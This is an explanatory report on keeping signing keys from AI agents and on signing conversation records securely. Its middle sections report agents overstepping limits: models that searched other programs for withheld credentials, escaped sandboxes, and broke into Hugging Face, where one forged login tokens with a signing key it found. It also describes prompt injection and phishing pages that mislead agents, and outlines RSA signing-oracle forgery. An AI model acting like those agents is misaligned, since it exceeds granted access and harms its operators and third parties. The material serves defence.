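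In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of the theft. Its signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory. Software should have removed any keys from the file, but a timing fault left this one in, and Microsoft's scanners then failed to detect it. Staff moved the file to a debugging system on the company's ordinary network. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer with access to that system. Microsoft had no logs that showed the theft, but called this the most probable route.

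Microsoft changed this explanation in March 2024, when it said it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading theory was still that the key had left the secure signing system because of mistakes and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The board also criticised the company for taking months to correct its September explanation.

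The theft is therefore not proof that a diagnostic file leaked the key, although Microsoft considered such a leak plausible despite safeguards designed to prevent it. There is much firmer evidence of the key's age. Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing its consumer keys that year after the process caused an outage, so the stolen key still worked in 2023.

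### Keeping keys out of text

AI companies can search text for keys before they train on it or show it to a model. Most private key files are easy to recognise because they begin with a line that identifies them. A bare 64-character key is harder to recognise because it looks like a 256-bit hash, which is common in public code. If the developer only wants to protect her own key, she can have a scanner calculate the public key for every 64-character string and compare it with hers. She doesn't need to give the scanner her private key.

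*The Secret Sharer* points out that no general filter catches every secret, because people write secrets in unexpected formats and make typing errors. The paper also describes an attempt to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate halves of the data and removing sentences the models disagreed on. This method missed some secrets, and it is unreliable when the same secret appears in both halves.

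Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, but companies often remove only whole duplicate documents or paragraphs. Removing duplicate documents would not have removed the repeats of the 87-character string that GPT-2 memorised, because all ten copies were in one document.

A stronger method, differential privacy, limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the training steps. In the *Secret Sharer* tests, it made the planted number impossible to extract, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. It protects a key less well when the key appears in many documents, because the small effects of each copy add up.

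*Hubble* recommends putting sensitive text early in training, so that the model has time to forget it. Results from Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that whether this works depends on how the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, changes during training. At a constant rate, GPT-OSS-20B best remembered the codes that appeared late in training. When the rate fell during training, it remembered those codes least, with a median exposure of 1.32 compared with 8.76 for early ones. The two results may not conflict, because *Hubble* concerns a model's initial training rather than later fine-tuning. Still, placing a key early isn't a dependable way to protect it.

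Redaction has to cover the whole key. Suppose a log hides 16 consecutive characters of a 64-character ECDSA key and shows the other 48. There are 2^64 ways to fill the gap, but a method called Pollard's kangaroo can use the public key to find the right one in about 2^33 steps, twice the square root of that number. At 20,000 steps per second, this takes about five days.

### Replacing a leaked key

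Once a key has appeared in text that a model might have learned or stored, the developer should replace it. Deleting the original file isn't enough, since GPT-2 reproduced text that had already disappeared from the web. The developer also can't assume the key is gone because the model doesn't output it when prompted. Carlini and colleagues found that some memorised strings appear only after a long enough prompt, and the developer can't try every prompt a forger might use.

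Replacing a key means making a new pair, giving the new public key to everyone who checks signatures, and having their software reject the old one. People often skip the last step. Of the leaked keys that Ferry and colleagues matched to certificates, 2,622 still had a valid certificate in September 2025. They found only 80 revoked certificates, and a compromised key was the stated reason for only three of these. They sent more than 4,300 emails to warn the owners and had received 54 replies by October.

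They then asked the companies that issue certificates to revoke them. These companies wanted proof that the private key had leaked, and would accept either the key itself or a message signed with it. A stranger who had found the key on GitHub could provide both.

The maximum life of a certificate will fall to 47 days in March 2029. This will limit the damage from a leaked key only if owners also change the key each time they renew. One leaked key in the study was linked to 4,614 certificates over three years.

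Before the developer re-signs her old records with the new key, she needs to know which ones are genuine, since some could be backdated forgeries. If she stored a list of the records' hashes elsewhere before the leak, she can use it to identify the genuine ones.

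## Can an AI agent reach a private key by running code?

A private key that never appears in a prompt, log or training set can still be stored in a file on someone's computer, and an agent that runs commands can often open that file. Most of the credentials known to have been exposed by agents are access tokens, which let the holder use an account. But in at least two cases in 2026, agents found signing keys and used them.

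### Access inherited from the account

When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks which user account the program runs under, not who chose the command or why. Suppose the developer keeps her private key in a file that only her account can open, then starts a coding agent from the same account. The file's permissions keep out other users but not the agent. Even if she only asks it to check a record's signature, which requires just the public key, it can open the private key too.

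Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of access "ambient authority" in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They studied skills, packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. A skill that runs on the developer's computer has all the access of the program that runs it, and nobody has to approve its use of each credential.

The developer has the same access. But an agent may run hundreds of commands that nobody reads, and text written by strangers can influence which ones it runs.

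Keys and other credentials are commonly within an agent's reach in five places:

- **Environment variables** are named values that a program receives when it starts. It normally passes copies to any program it starts in turn, so the agent's commands can see them too.
- **Configuration files** contain a program's settings, often including passwords and keys in plain text.
- **Build systems** test and publish software automatically. They hold tokens for publishing it and sometimes keys for signing it, and an agent that can change the build instructions may be able to get at both.
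- **Cloud credentials** let a rented server use its provider's other services. Programs on the server can often request them, and they may open a store that contains further keys.
- **The memory of other programs** can contain a key, because a signing program has to load the key before it can sign. An administrator can read that memory, and on some systems so can other programs under the same account.

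### Credentials that agents find by accident

An agent can expose a secret while looking for something harmless. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that read an entire configuration file in ten separate sessions. When it couldn't find the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed working passwords and tokens. Udinmwen mentions no signing key, but one stored in the same place would also have entered the model's text. The case comes from a security vendor and doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

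Chen and colleagues measured how often skills expose credentials. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226 and searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials. They then ran 3,156 suspicious skills in Claude Code with fake credentials and manually reviewed those that seemed to leak them. They confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials. The creators of 83 of these did so on purpose.

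Leftover debugging lines that print a password or token to the screen accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 unintentional leaks. These lines do little harm on a programmer's own computer, but agent software gives the model whatever a command prints.

The fake credentials in these tests imitated access keys for online services, so the results are weak evidence about signing keys. However, Chen and colleagues found one skill that exposed a signing key. The skill packages Mac software, and while signing a program it writes a 4096-bit RSA private key to a shared temporary folder. They warn that another program could copy the key before the skill deletes it, and then sign software in the developer's name. Other accounts could read the key only if the file's permissions allowed it, but an agent running under the same account as the skill could read it regardless.

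Tool servers, which give agents access to outside services, add to the number of stored secrets. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers that used the Model Context Protocol. About 29% relied on a fixed token or access key, which the user's software has to store. Another 41% asked for no credentials, so anyone could use their tools. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found that some servers' code exposed their owners' working keys for AI services. Both studies concern access credentials, and neither counts signing keys.

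Sometimes a person gives the agent the credential. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports claims that an Accenture contractor gave Claude Code a login for a Pentagon network, and that the agent sent the login to an outside website. The allegations involve a login rather than a signing key, and Accenture says an independent investigation found them to be without merit.

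### Hostile text

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the text it reads in the same input. A conversation record could contain an instruction for the agent checking it to open the signing key and send the key to a stranger. The record's signature would protect against this only if the agent's software checked the signature before the model read the text.

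To test the effect of hostile text, Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three times normally and three times with malicious instructions in the material it processed. Of the 520 leaky skills, 237 leaked at least once in the hostile runs but no more than once in the normal runs. This may overstate the effect, because the study's threshold was one leak in the hostile runs but two in the normal runs. A skill that leaked at random in a third of its runs, whatever it read, would fall in this group about half the time.

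An attacker who can deceive a model about where it is sending a secret may not need to give it any instructions. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on phishing pages, which imitate real services to collect people's details. Every model sent account information to phishing pages in some runs, even when its task was to sort an inbox and nobody had asked it to log in. In a harder test, the user had a real task to complete, but the email about it linked to a phishing page. The best model completed the task through the real site, without leaking anything, in only 27.7% of cases.

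These tests involved passwords and personal details. An agent that gives a password to a fake login page might also upload a signing key to a fake "key verification" page, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test this.

### The Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers used AI tools on other people's computers to look for secrets. They began with Nx, a set of software-building tools installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, that the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automation to steal its token for publishing on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. On 26 August they published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed online for four hours.

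Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a hidden program under their own account. The program used ordinary code to collect environment variables and tokens. It also looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. Unlike the usual prompt injection, the attackers' program started the AI tools and instructed them directly, but it relied on the same access that the tools inherit from the user.

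GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets in the stolen data, most commonly access credentials for services such as GitHub, npm and OpenAI. The AI tools contributed few of these secrets, and produced the requested list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the program tried to use them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files the attackers obtained with AI's help. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and in many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own folder.

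The attackers' program also searched for private SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers, and for cryptocurrency wallets, whose private keys sign payments. Wiz saw no successful theft from wallets, and neither company says how many signing keys the attackers obtained.

The token the attackers stole from Nx was an access token, and this helped expose them. Genuine Nx releases have a signature showing that they came from the project's build system. The malicious versions lacked it, so the Nx team knew they had come from somewhere else. But npm doesn't block unsigned packages, so people had already installed them.

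### Agents that look for credentials themselves

Some agents have searched for credentials to finish a task, without an attacker telling them to. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports that earlier versions of the model looked for credentials by inspecting other running programs, and in several cases gained access to ones that Anthropic had withheld. These were for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API, so they were account credentials, not signing keys.

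Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for the later Mythos 5.1 that the model overreached in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, each time to complete the user's task. That could still mean up to 100 cases per million completions, though the figure doesn't show how many involved credentials.

The most serious known cases come from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, and affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's incident report describes an early sign in May 2026, when an agent couldn't find a file it needed for a training task and searched for it using a Hugging Face token that somebody had left exposed online. On 10 July, another agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. By 13 July, agents had broken into Hugging Face's own systems, where they expected to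 find material that would help with their tests.

The users' credentials were access tokens, but the agents also reached a signing key. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an agent found the private key for signing login tokens among the secrets stored on a group of servers, and could then make its own valid tokens. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) also lists this key, and adds that nearly every step after the initial break-in used valid credentials or permissions the system had already granted.

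The agent's forged tokens used EdDSA, the family of schemes that includes Ed25519. The agent had the key, so it didn't have to break the scheme to make them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate OpenAI test, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

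Agents had also obtained an administrator token in June without a signing key. An agent sent a false token with an invalid signature to a service that renews tokens, and the service returned a properly signed one, as CyberScoop also describes. This was a fault in the service's checks, like the faults in Java and Forge.

These cases show that a capable agent can recognise a signing key and use it without help. They don't show how an ordinary coding agent would behave, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, although the agents may have been able to make one.

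### Keeping the private key out of reach

The developer can tell an agent not to open her key file, but these cases suggest she shouldn't rely on it to obey. If she keeps her keys outside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses an agent can use, running the agent inside it prevents many accidents. But OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The key is safer if a separate program or device holds it and does the signing.

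| Where the private key is | What stops the agent from copying it | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| File in the agent's account | Nothing | Any command that opens the file |
| Signing program under another account on the same computer | The operating system | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the operating system |
| Signing program on another computer | The agent has no access to that computer | A stored login, or a flaw in the signing program |
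| Cloud key service that signs | The provider doesn't release the key | A copy from before the key was uploaded |
| Hardware security module | The device refuses to export the key | A backup or earlier copy, or a physical attack |

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that receives a hash and returns a signature. A cloud key service can do the same over the internet. If Hugging Face's token key had been in a device like this, the agent might still have been able to request signatures, but it couldn't have copied the key and used it elsewhere. The developer should let the device generate the key, because a key she makes on her laptop and uploads may remain in a file or backup.

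Some cloud services only store secrets, and send them to any program with the right permission. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool servers, recommends these services over environment variables and configuration files. It also recommends that programs decrypt a secret only when they need it and clear it from memory afterwards. Hugging Face adopted a key management service for some of its customers' secrets after an earlier break-in in 2024, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets of its Spaces*. Such a service leaves fewer copies of a secret for an agent to find by accident. But an agent whose account has permission to request the signing key can still get it, so the developer needs a service that signs without releasing the key.

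The agent will still need access tokens for its own work. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping them in a vault, with an intermediary between the vault and the model. If the model generates a request to upload a file, for example, the intermediary adds the token and sends the request. The token never enters the model's input, so the model can't reveal it. Hostile text could still cause the model to request an upload of the wrong file, so the intermediary also has to restrict which requests it will send.

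Tokens that expire quickly are less useful to a thief. In the Nx case, Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the pages that exposed them. Tokens with a ten-minute life would have expired by then. Nx no longer keeps a publishing token. Instead, its build system proves its identity to npm at each release, and a person has to approve the release in case someone has taken over the build system.

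Short token lifetimes don't help if the signing key leaks, as it did at Hugging Face, because the thief can keep signing new tokens.

The developer's model only checks signatures, so she can keep the private key off its machine. She signs the records on another computer and copies the records, their signatures and the public key to the model's machine. Even an agent with full administrator rights could search every file and every program's memory on that machine without finding the private key. HMAC doesn't allow this separation because it uses the same secret key to create and check each authentication code.

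She also has to make sure the agent can't get from its own machine to the signing machine, for example with a saved login or a cloud credential. She should run the check somewhere the agent can't replace the public key or the checking program.

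## Can an agent get false statements signed without seeing the key?

Keeping the private key on another machine stops an agent from copying it, but some program still has to request signatures from that machine. Suppose the developer wants each conversation record signed as soon as the conversation ends, so she lets her agent send records to a signing service, which signs what it receives and never reveals the key. A hostile web page then misleads the agent into sending a record in which a user approves a refund that he never mentioned. The service hashes the record, signs the hash and returns a valid signature.

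Cryptographers wouldn't call this a forgery, because the service did sign the false record. But someone reading the record later wants to know whether the user approved the refund, and a genuine signature on a false record misleads them as much as a forged one. The deception may also be harder to discover, because no key has leaked and the signature will always pass verification.

A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the key's owner read it and agreed.

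### Signers who approved something else

In 2012, Adobe found its own valid signature on malicious programs. Attackers had taken over a server that Adobe used to build software, and they used its access to the company's signing system to submit the programs for signing. Adobe kept the private key in a hardware security module and saw no sign that anyone had extracted it. In 2020, SolarWinds, which makes network management software, signed and shipped updates with a back door because attackers had changed the code while the company's build system was compiling it.

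People can make the same mistake as an automatic service. On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several people's signatures. Attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the wallet software, and altered the web page on which Bybit's staff prepared transactions. The page displayed the routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' hardware devices. One field in that transaction was 1 instead of 0, which made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own authority. That code replaced the program controlling the wallet, and the attackers then took about $1.5 billion, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

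The private keys never left the signers' devices, and every signature was genuine. The devices showed some details of the real transaction, but in a technical form that was hard to interpret. Requiring several signers didn't help much, since they all relied on the same altered page. Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, had lost about $50 million in a similar way four months earlier.

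An agent could put the developer in the position of Bybit's signers. If it prepares a record and also writes the summary she reads before approving it, the summary might omit the one line that matters.

### Agents with signing powers

Some companies now let agents sign their own requests, mainly for shopping. SecuritySenses carries a Cloudflare announcement about two such schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which are meant to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots.

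Visa's protocol uses signed web requests. When an agent opens a product page, its software signs the shop's address, the page's path, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a nonce. It also adds a label that distinguishes browsing from paying. The shop looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature. Someone who copies the request can't use it at another shop or after it expires, and the shop can refuse a nonce it has seen before.

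These limits prevent others from impersonating the agent, but they don't show whether the user wanted the purchase. The signature also protects only the parts of the request that the software signed. If these don't include the order or a hash of it, someone who can alter the request in transit could change the order without invalidating the signature.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's consent in signed mandates. When the user is present, she approves the exact items and price, and her device signs them. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs a mandate with conditions such as the type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent carries the mandate but doesn't hold the key used to sign it.

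Suppose the mandate allows the agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. A hostile page can't use it to make the agent spend $1,000, but it could still cause the agent to buy the wrong shoes for $119 from a dishonest shop, and every signature would be valid. Software can enforce a price or a date, but not easily a condition like "comfortable". Mandates limit how much money a misled agent can lose, and they leave evidence of what the user agreed to.

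### Turning old answers into new forgeries

In all of these cases, the attacker needs the signer's help with every false statement, so cutting off his access stops him. But in September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria showed that if a signing service applies RSA to any number it receives, without hashing or padding, an attacker who has collected enough answers can forge new signatures after losing access. These are forgeries in the strict sense, because the service never signed the messages.

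With the toy RSA key, the attacker asks the service to sign the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and gets back 1027, 1857 and 385. After the developer cuts him off, he wants a signature on a false record with the hash 1229. Multiplying RSA signatures gives the signature on the product, so he can already sign any product of 2s, 3s and 5s, but 1229 is prime. He therefore multiplies it by 2^17, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 3233, and 30 is 2 × 3 × 5. Multiplying his three stored signatures modulo 3233 gives 1885, the signature on 30. The signature on 2^17 is 2, so he divides 1885 by 2 modulo 3233 and gets 2559, which passes the check for the hash 1229.

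At real key sizes this simple version takes too long, because numbers that long almost never split into small primes. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) describes a faster method based on the number field sieve, which is normally used for factoring. The sieve pairs each number with a partner in a second number system. The partner corresponds to a much smaller whole number, which is more likely to split into small primes.

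To factor N, an attacker needs pairs in which both members split into small factors. A forger can have the service sign one member of each pair, so he needs only the other to split. If the public exponent is 17, he combines many such pairs so that each small factor of the unsigned members appears a multiple of 17 times in their product. That product is then a 17th power, and its 17th root gives him an equation linking the signatures he has collected to one he hasn't.

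The running times of both methods have the form

exp( c × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ).

For factoring, c is the cube root of 64/9, or about 1.92. For the method of Joux and colleagues, it is the cube root of 32/9, or about 1.53. The exponent is therefore about a fifth smaller at any key length, which fits the estimates for the 2026 attack that Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports:

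| Key length | Operations to factor the key | Operations to forge, after using an unpadded signing service |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

### The attack on a 1024-bit key

The researchers carried out the attack on a 1024-bit key, using Thales Luna hardware security modules as the signing service. According to the French report *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA*, they made about 2^32 (4.3 billion) requests. The computation then ran for five months on an ordinary university cluster and took 1,380 core-years, equivalent to about 3,300 processor cores running continuously for that time.

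Xakep, a Russian computer security magazine, estimates that factoring such a key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years of work, 360 to 725 times as much. The operation counts in the table imply a factor of about 33,000, so the exponents should be read as rough estimates.

Reports differ on what the 1,380 core-years cover. Xakep gives that figure as the total, but the French report counts it as preparation only and adds 180 core-years for making new signatures. If each forgery takes 180 core-years, the same cluster would need about 20 days to make one, so the attacker couldn't produce false records in bulk.

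Karsten Nohl, a cryptographer quoted by Xakep, said the work would be a conceptual breakthrough if peer review confirmed it, because people had assumed that breaking RSA was as hard as factoring. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, was less impressed, noting that the method dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. Schneier is right about the history, but the demonstration still matters because operators could previously dismiss the method as theory, and now there is a measurement of what it takes to forge signatures under a key in a commercial security device.

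The attack is far from practical for longer keys. A 2048-bit key would take 2^90 operations rather than 2^65, which is about 34 million times as much work. That comes to around 46 billion core-years, or 46,000 years on a million cores. Still, when a service uses 2048-bit keys this way, they fall well below the usual target of 128 bits of security.

### Which services are exposed

The attacker needs a service that will apply the private key to numbers of his choice. Some services do this deliberately, to protect their users' privacy. In a blind signature, the user disguises a message before sending it, as in the toy attack. He multiplies 1229 by 2^17 and sends the result, 30. The service returns 1885, and he divides by 2 to get 2559. The service has signed 1229 without seeing it, so it can't later connect that signature to the user, but it also can't check what it is signing.

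Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, uses RSA blind signatures. Cloudflare uses Privacy Pass tokens to let people connect to privacy services, such as Apple's Private Relay, while collecting as little information about them as possible. Xakep reports that an attacker would need about 2^43 (8.8 trillion) tokens. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, compared this to the traffic that Cloudflare handles in a day. Collecting that many tokens in one day would mean requesting about 100 million per second. Most Privacy Pass services also change their keys regularly, which gives an attacker less time.

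The security proof for RSA blind signatures doesn't rule out such an attack at a particular key size. *The One-More-RSA-Inversion Problems and the Security of Chaum's Blind Signature Scheme* (2003) bases the proof on the special assumption that nobody can efficiently produce more signatures than the service has given them. The conference abstract of *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* lists producing these extra signatures among the problems its method addresses. The assumption still holds formally, but the attack makes a given key length less secure than the difficulty of factoring suggests.

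Hardware modules can be exposed too. Tom's Hardware lists smart cards, USB security tokens and code-signing systems that use PKCS #11, a common interface for such devices that includes an unpadded mode. A service that decrypts messages can be just as useful to a forger, because unpadded RSA decryption is the same calculation as signing.

Ordinary RSA signatures are safer because the signer hashes the record and adds padding. The researchers consider their attack impractical against the two usual methods, PKCS#1 v1.5 and PSS. An attacker who can only submit records gets signatures on long numbers he didn't choose, and never on 2, 3 or 5. But this protection depends on where the padding happens. If the developer's software pads each hash and then sends it to a device in unpadded mode, an agent that can reach the device directly can skip the padding and send any number.

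### Google DeepMind's extension to padded signatures

The researchers wrote their code by hand and used neither AI nor graphics processors. Heninger thought both would almost certainly reduce the cost further. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, had improved the attack.

The agents' main result, described in the Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, is that padding with fixed data stops protecting a signature if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Forging is then no harder than without padding. The 2007 method already covered a related case, in which the service signs a fixed number plus a small number the attacker chooses.

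Standard signatures don't meet this condition. With PKCS#1 v1.5 and a 256-bit hash, the hash fills a quarter of a 1024-bit block and an eighth of a 2048-bit block, and the attacker can't freely choose the hash. The risk is greater when a service pads data without hashing it first. One standard PKCS #11 mode does this and accepts up to 117 bytes of data for a 128-byte block, so anyone who can send requests in that mode can control over 90% of the block. The news report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the agents' method works in this mode, but the developer has no reason to leave the mode switched on.

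The report's headline says the encryption was broken "in seconds", but its own figures contradict this. The report gives a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on 1024-bit keys, a 3.5-fold saving in processor time, and a total below a thousandth of the computation needed for factoring. It doesn't identify the best known attack or state what the 3.5-fold saving is relative to. The figures are consistent if the saving is relative to the September attack. Dividing that attack's 1,380 core-years by 3.5 gives about 394, and 1,600 times that is about 630,000, which is within the estimate for factoring. On this reading, factoring was the best earlier attack on signatures with such padding, and the new method still takes centuries on one core.

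The agents also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together that reduces the average work for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30. Neither result threatens padded and hashed signatures under 2048-bit keys.

This is the clearest case so far of AI making signatures easier to forge. But the agents improved a published method by working on its mathematics, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK. The attack also uses information from a signing service, not from checking signatures.

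### Rules for a signing service

A signing service is safest if it builds the record it signs. The developer's software already passes every message between the user and the model, so it can keep its own copy of the conversation. The agent then sends only the conversation's number, and the service assembles the record from that copy and signs it. A misled agent cannot add an approval that the user never gave. It can still write "the user approved the refund" in its own replies, but the record will attribute that sentence to the model.

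The service should also put a fixed label such as "conversation record" into everything it signs and use the key only for signing these records. Otherwise, an agent might get the service to sign text that another program accepts as a login token or a payment.

The service should do the hashing and padding itself, so that the agent can't bypass them. If a hardware module holds an RSA key, the developer should switch off the modes that sign unpadded or unhashed data. She could also use Ed25519, since the attack works only on RSA.

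A rate limit makes it much harder to collect billions of answers. At one signature per second, 2^32 requests would take 136 years. The limit has to apply to the key rather than to each agent, because 1,000 agents making one request per second each could make that many requests in 50 days. A rate limit offers little protection against an agent that needs only one false record signed.

To trace false statements after they have been signed, the service needs a log that the agent can't change. The log should record every request, with the time, the agent's identity and the hash of what was signed. If the developer later learns that an agent was misled on Tuesday, she can find the records signed at its request that day, which she couldn't do from the signatures alone. The log can also expose forgeries, since a valid signature on a record that isn't in the log must have been made outside the service.

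Changing the key regularly protects tokens better than records. A token expires within minutes or days, so a forgery that takes five months to prepare is useless if the service has changed its key by then. The developer's records may have to stay valid for years, so an attacker who finishes his computation after the key is retired could still pass off a backdated forgery, unless the developer checks it against her log.

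A second person or system should also have to approve records with serious consequences, such as approvals of large payments. That approver has to see what the service is about to sign, displayed by software the agent can't influence. After the 2012 attack, Adobe had people verify offline that each file was Adobe software before signing it. This step works only if approvals are rare enough for people to read each one, so the developer should let the service sign routine records automatically.

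## How can records be signed so that an AI can check them and not forge them?

The developer's signing service now runs on a separate machine and builds each record from its own copy of the conversation. If it signs every record separately, someone who can edit the stored files could still remove a record, or present an old one as new, and every remaining signature would pass. The service can expose most of this tampering by signing a numbered log in which each entry refers to the one before.

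### The fields of an entry

Suppose a customer, Ana, has three conversations with the developer's assistant. On Monday she asks about a late parcel, on Tuesday she turns down a refund, and on Thursday she approves one of $40. The service writes these entries, with made-up four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log name | Ana, support | Ana, support | Ana, support |
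| Sequence number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Time | Monday 09:00 | Tuesday 14:30 | Thursday 11:15 |
| Hash of the conversation | 5d20 | 91c7 | e4b8 |
| Hash of the previous entry | none | 7a3f | c086 |
| Key identifier | K1 | K1 | K1 |

The service signs all six fields together. Entry 2 includes the hash of all of entry 1 (7a3f), and entry 3 includes the hash of entry 2 (c086). *NovaFabric* (2026) applies such chains to AI agents and traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to time-stamp documents.

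The log name stops anyone from passing off Ana's history as another customer's. The sequence number reveals gaps, and the time can be compared with an outside clock. The checking program uses the key identifier to choose the right public key after the developer has replaced one. The program must look that key up in its own list, not in the record.

The entry contains a hash of the conversation instead of the text, so if Ana asks, the developer can delete the text without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) handles deletion similarly. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for AI agents, instead replaces the whole deleted record with a marker. The next record's hash then no longer matches, so the checker has to accept a stated exception. The draft also says that nobody can recover content from its hash. However, an attacker can guess a short message such as "Yes, refund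 me" and check the guess by hashing it. The service can prevent this by hashing a random string along with each conversation and deleting both together.

Sharif includes each record's signature in the hash that links it to the next record. The developer should leave the signature out of that hash, because anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one for the same record. Substituting the second signature would break the link even though the record's content hadn't changed. Re-signing old records with a new key would also break the chain.

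### Six ways to tamper with the log

An attacker can carry out the first five manipulations in the table with only access to the stored files. The last also requires the private key or control of the signing service.

| Manipulation | Would the signatures alone expose it? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Altering Tuesday's conversation | Yes | Its hash no longer matches the signed entry |
| Inserting an entry | Only if the entry is invented | The missing signature; for a copied entry, its number and previous hash |
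| Deleting entry 2 | No | The numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 refers to c086 instead of 7a3f |
| Cutting off entry 3 | No | An outside record of the log's length and latest hash |
| Replaying Thursday's approval elsewhere | No | The log name or the sequence number |
| Back-dating a new entry | No | An outside time stamp |

If an attacker deletes entry 3, the cut is hard to notice because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid log. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, which should state how many records there are. This exposes a cut within a finished session, but an attacker could remove the whole session, including its closing record. The developer therefore needs a checkpoint, which is a signed statement that the log has three entries and the latest hash is 2bd9. Someone the attacker can't influence should hold a copy.

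An old checkpoint can also mislead, because Wednesday's genuine checkpoint still matches a log that is missing Thursday's entry. To get a current checkpoint, the checking program can send the service a new random number and require the signed reply to include it.

If an attacker copies Ana's approval into Ben's log, the log name in the approval won't match. If he adds it to Ana's log again as a fourth entry, its entry number will still be 3. But no field stops a model from reading the approval in its proper place and applying it to a different refund. The conversation should therefore state which order and amount Ana approved.

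Sharif's rules forbid dating an entry earlier than the one before it, but someone who controls the service could still sign entry 4 on Saturday and date it Friday. An outside organisation called a time-stamping authority can expose this. The service sends the authority the entry's hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the hash and the current time. A Saturday stamp on a Friday entry doesn't prove fraud, because the connection may have failed on Friday, but it leaves the Friday date without support.

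The stamp shows that the entry existed by Saturday, but the entry could be older. To show that an entry isn't older than its stated date, the service can include a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block.

An attacker with the private key could also change Tuesday's entry, then recalculate and sign every later one, and the new chain would pass every internal check. *aiAuthZ* points out that only an outside copy of the latest hash exposes a rewrite of the whole log.

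### Public logs and co-signers

Websites face a similar problem. Browsers trust a site's certificate if a recognised company has signed it, so a certificate issued to the wrong person passes the check, and the site's owner may never find out. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs to which operators can add certificates but from which they can't remove any without being detected. According to the IETF, the logs let the people affected find wrongly issued certificates but don't prevent them from being issued.

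These logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a log of eight entries includes entry 3, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root.

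A proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 such hashes, less than a kilobyte in total. *Right to History* (2026) cites a working system whose proofs took 3 kilobytes for a log of that size. A similar proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries.

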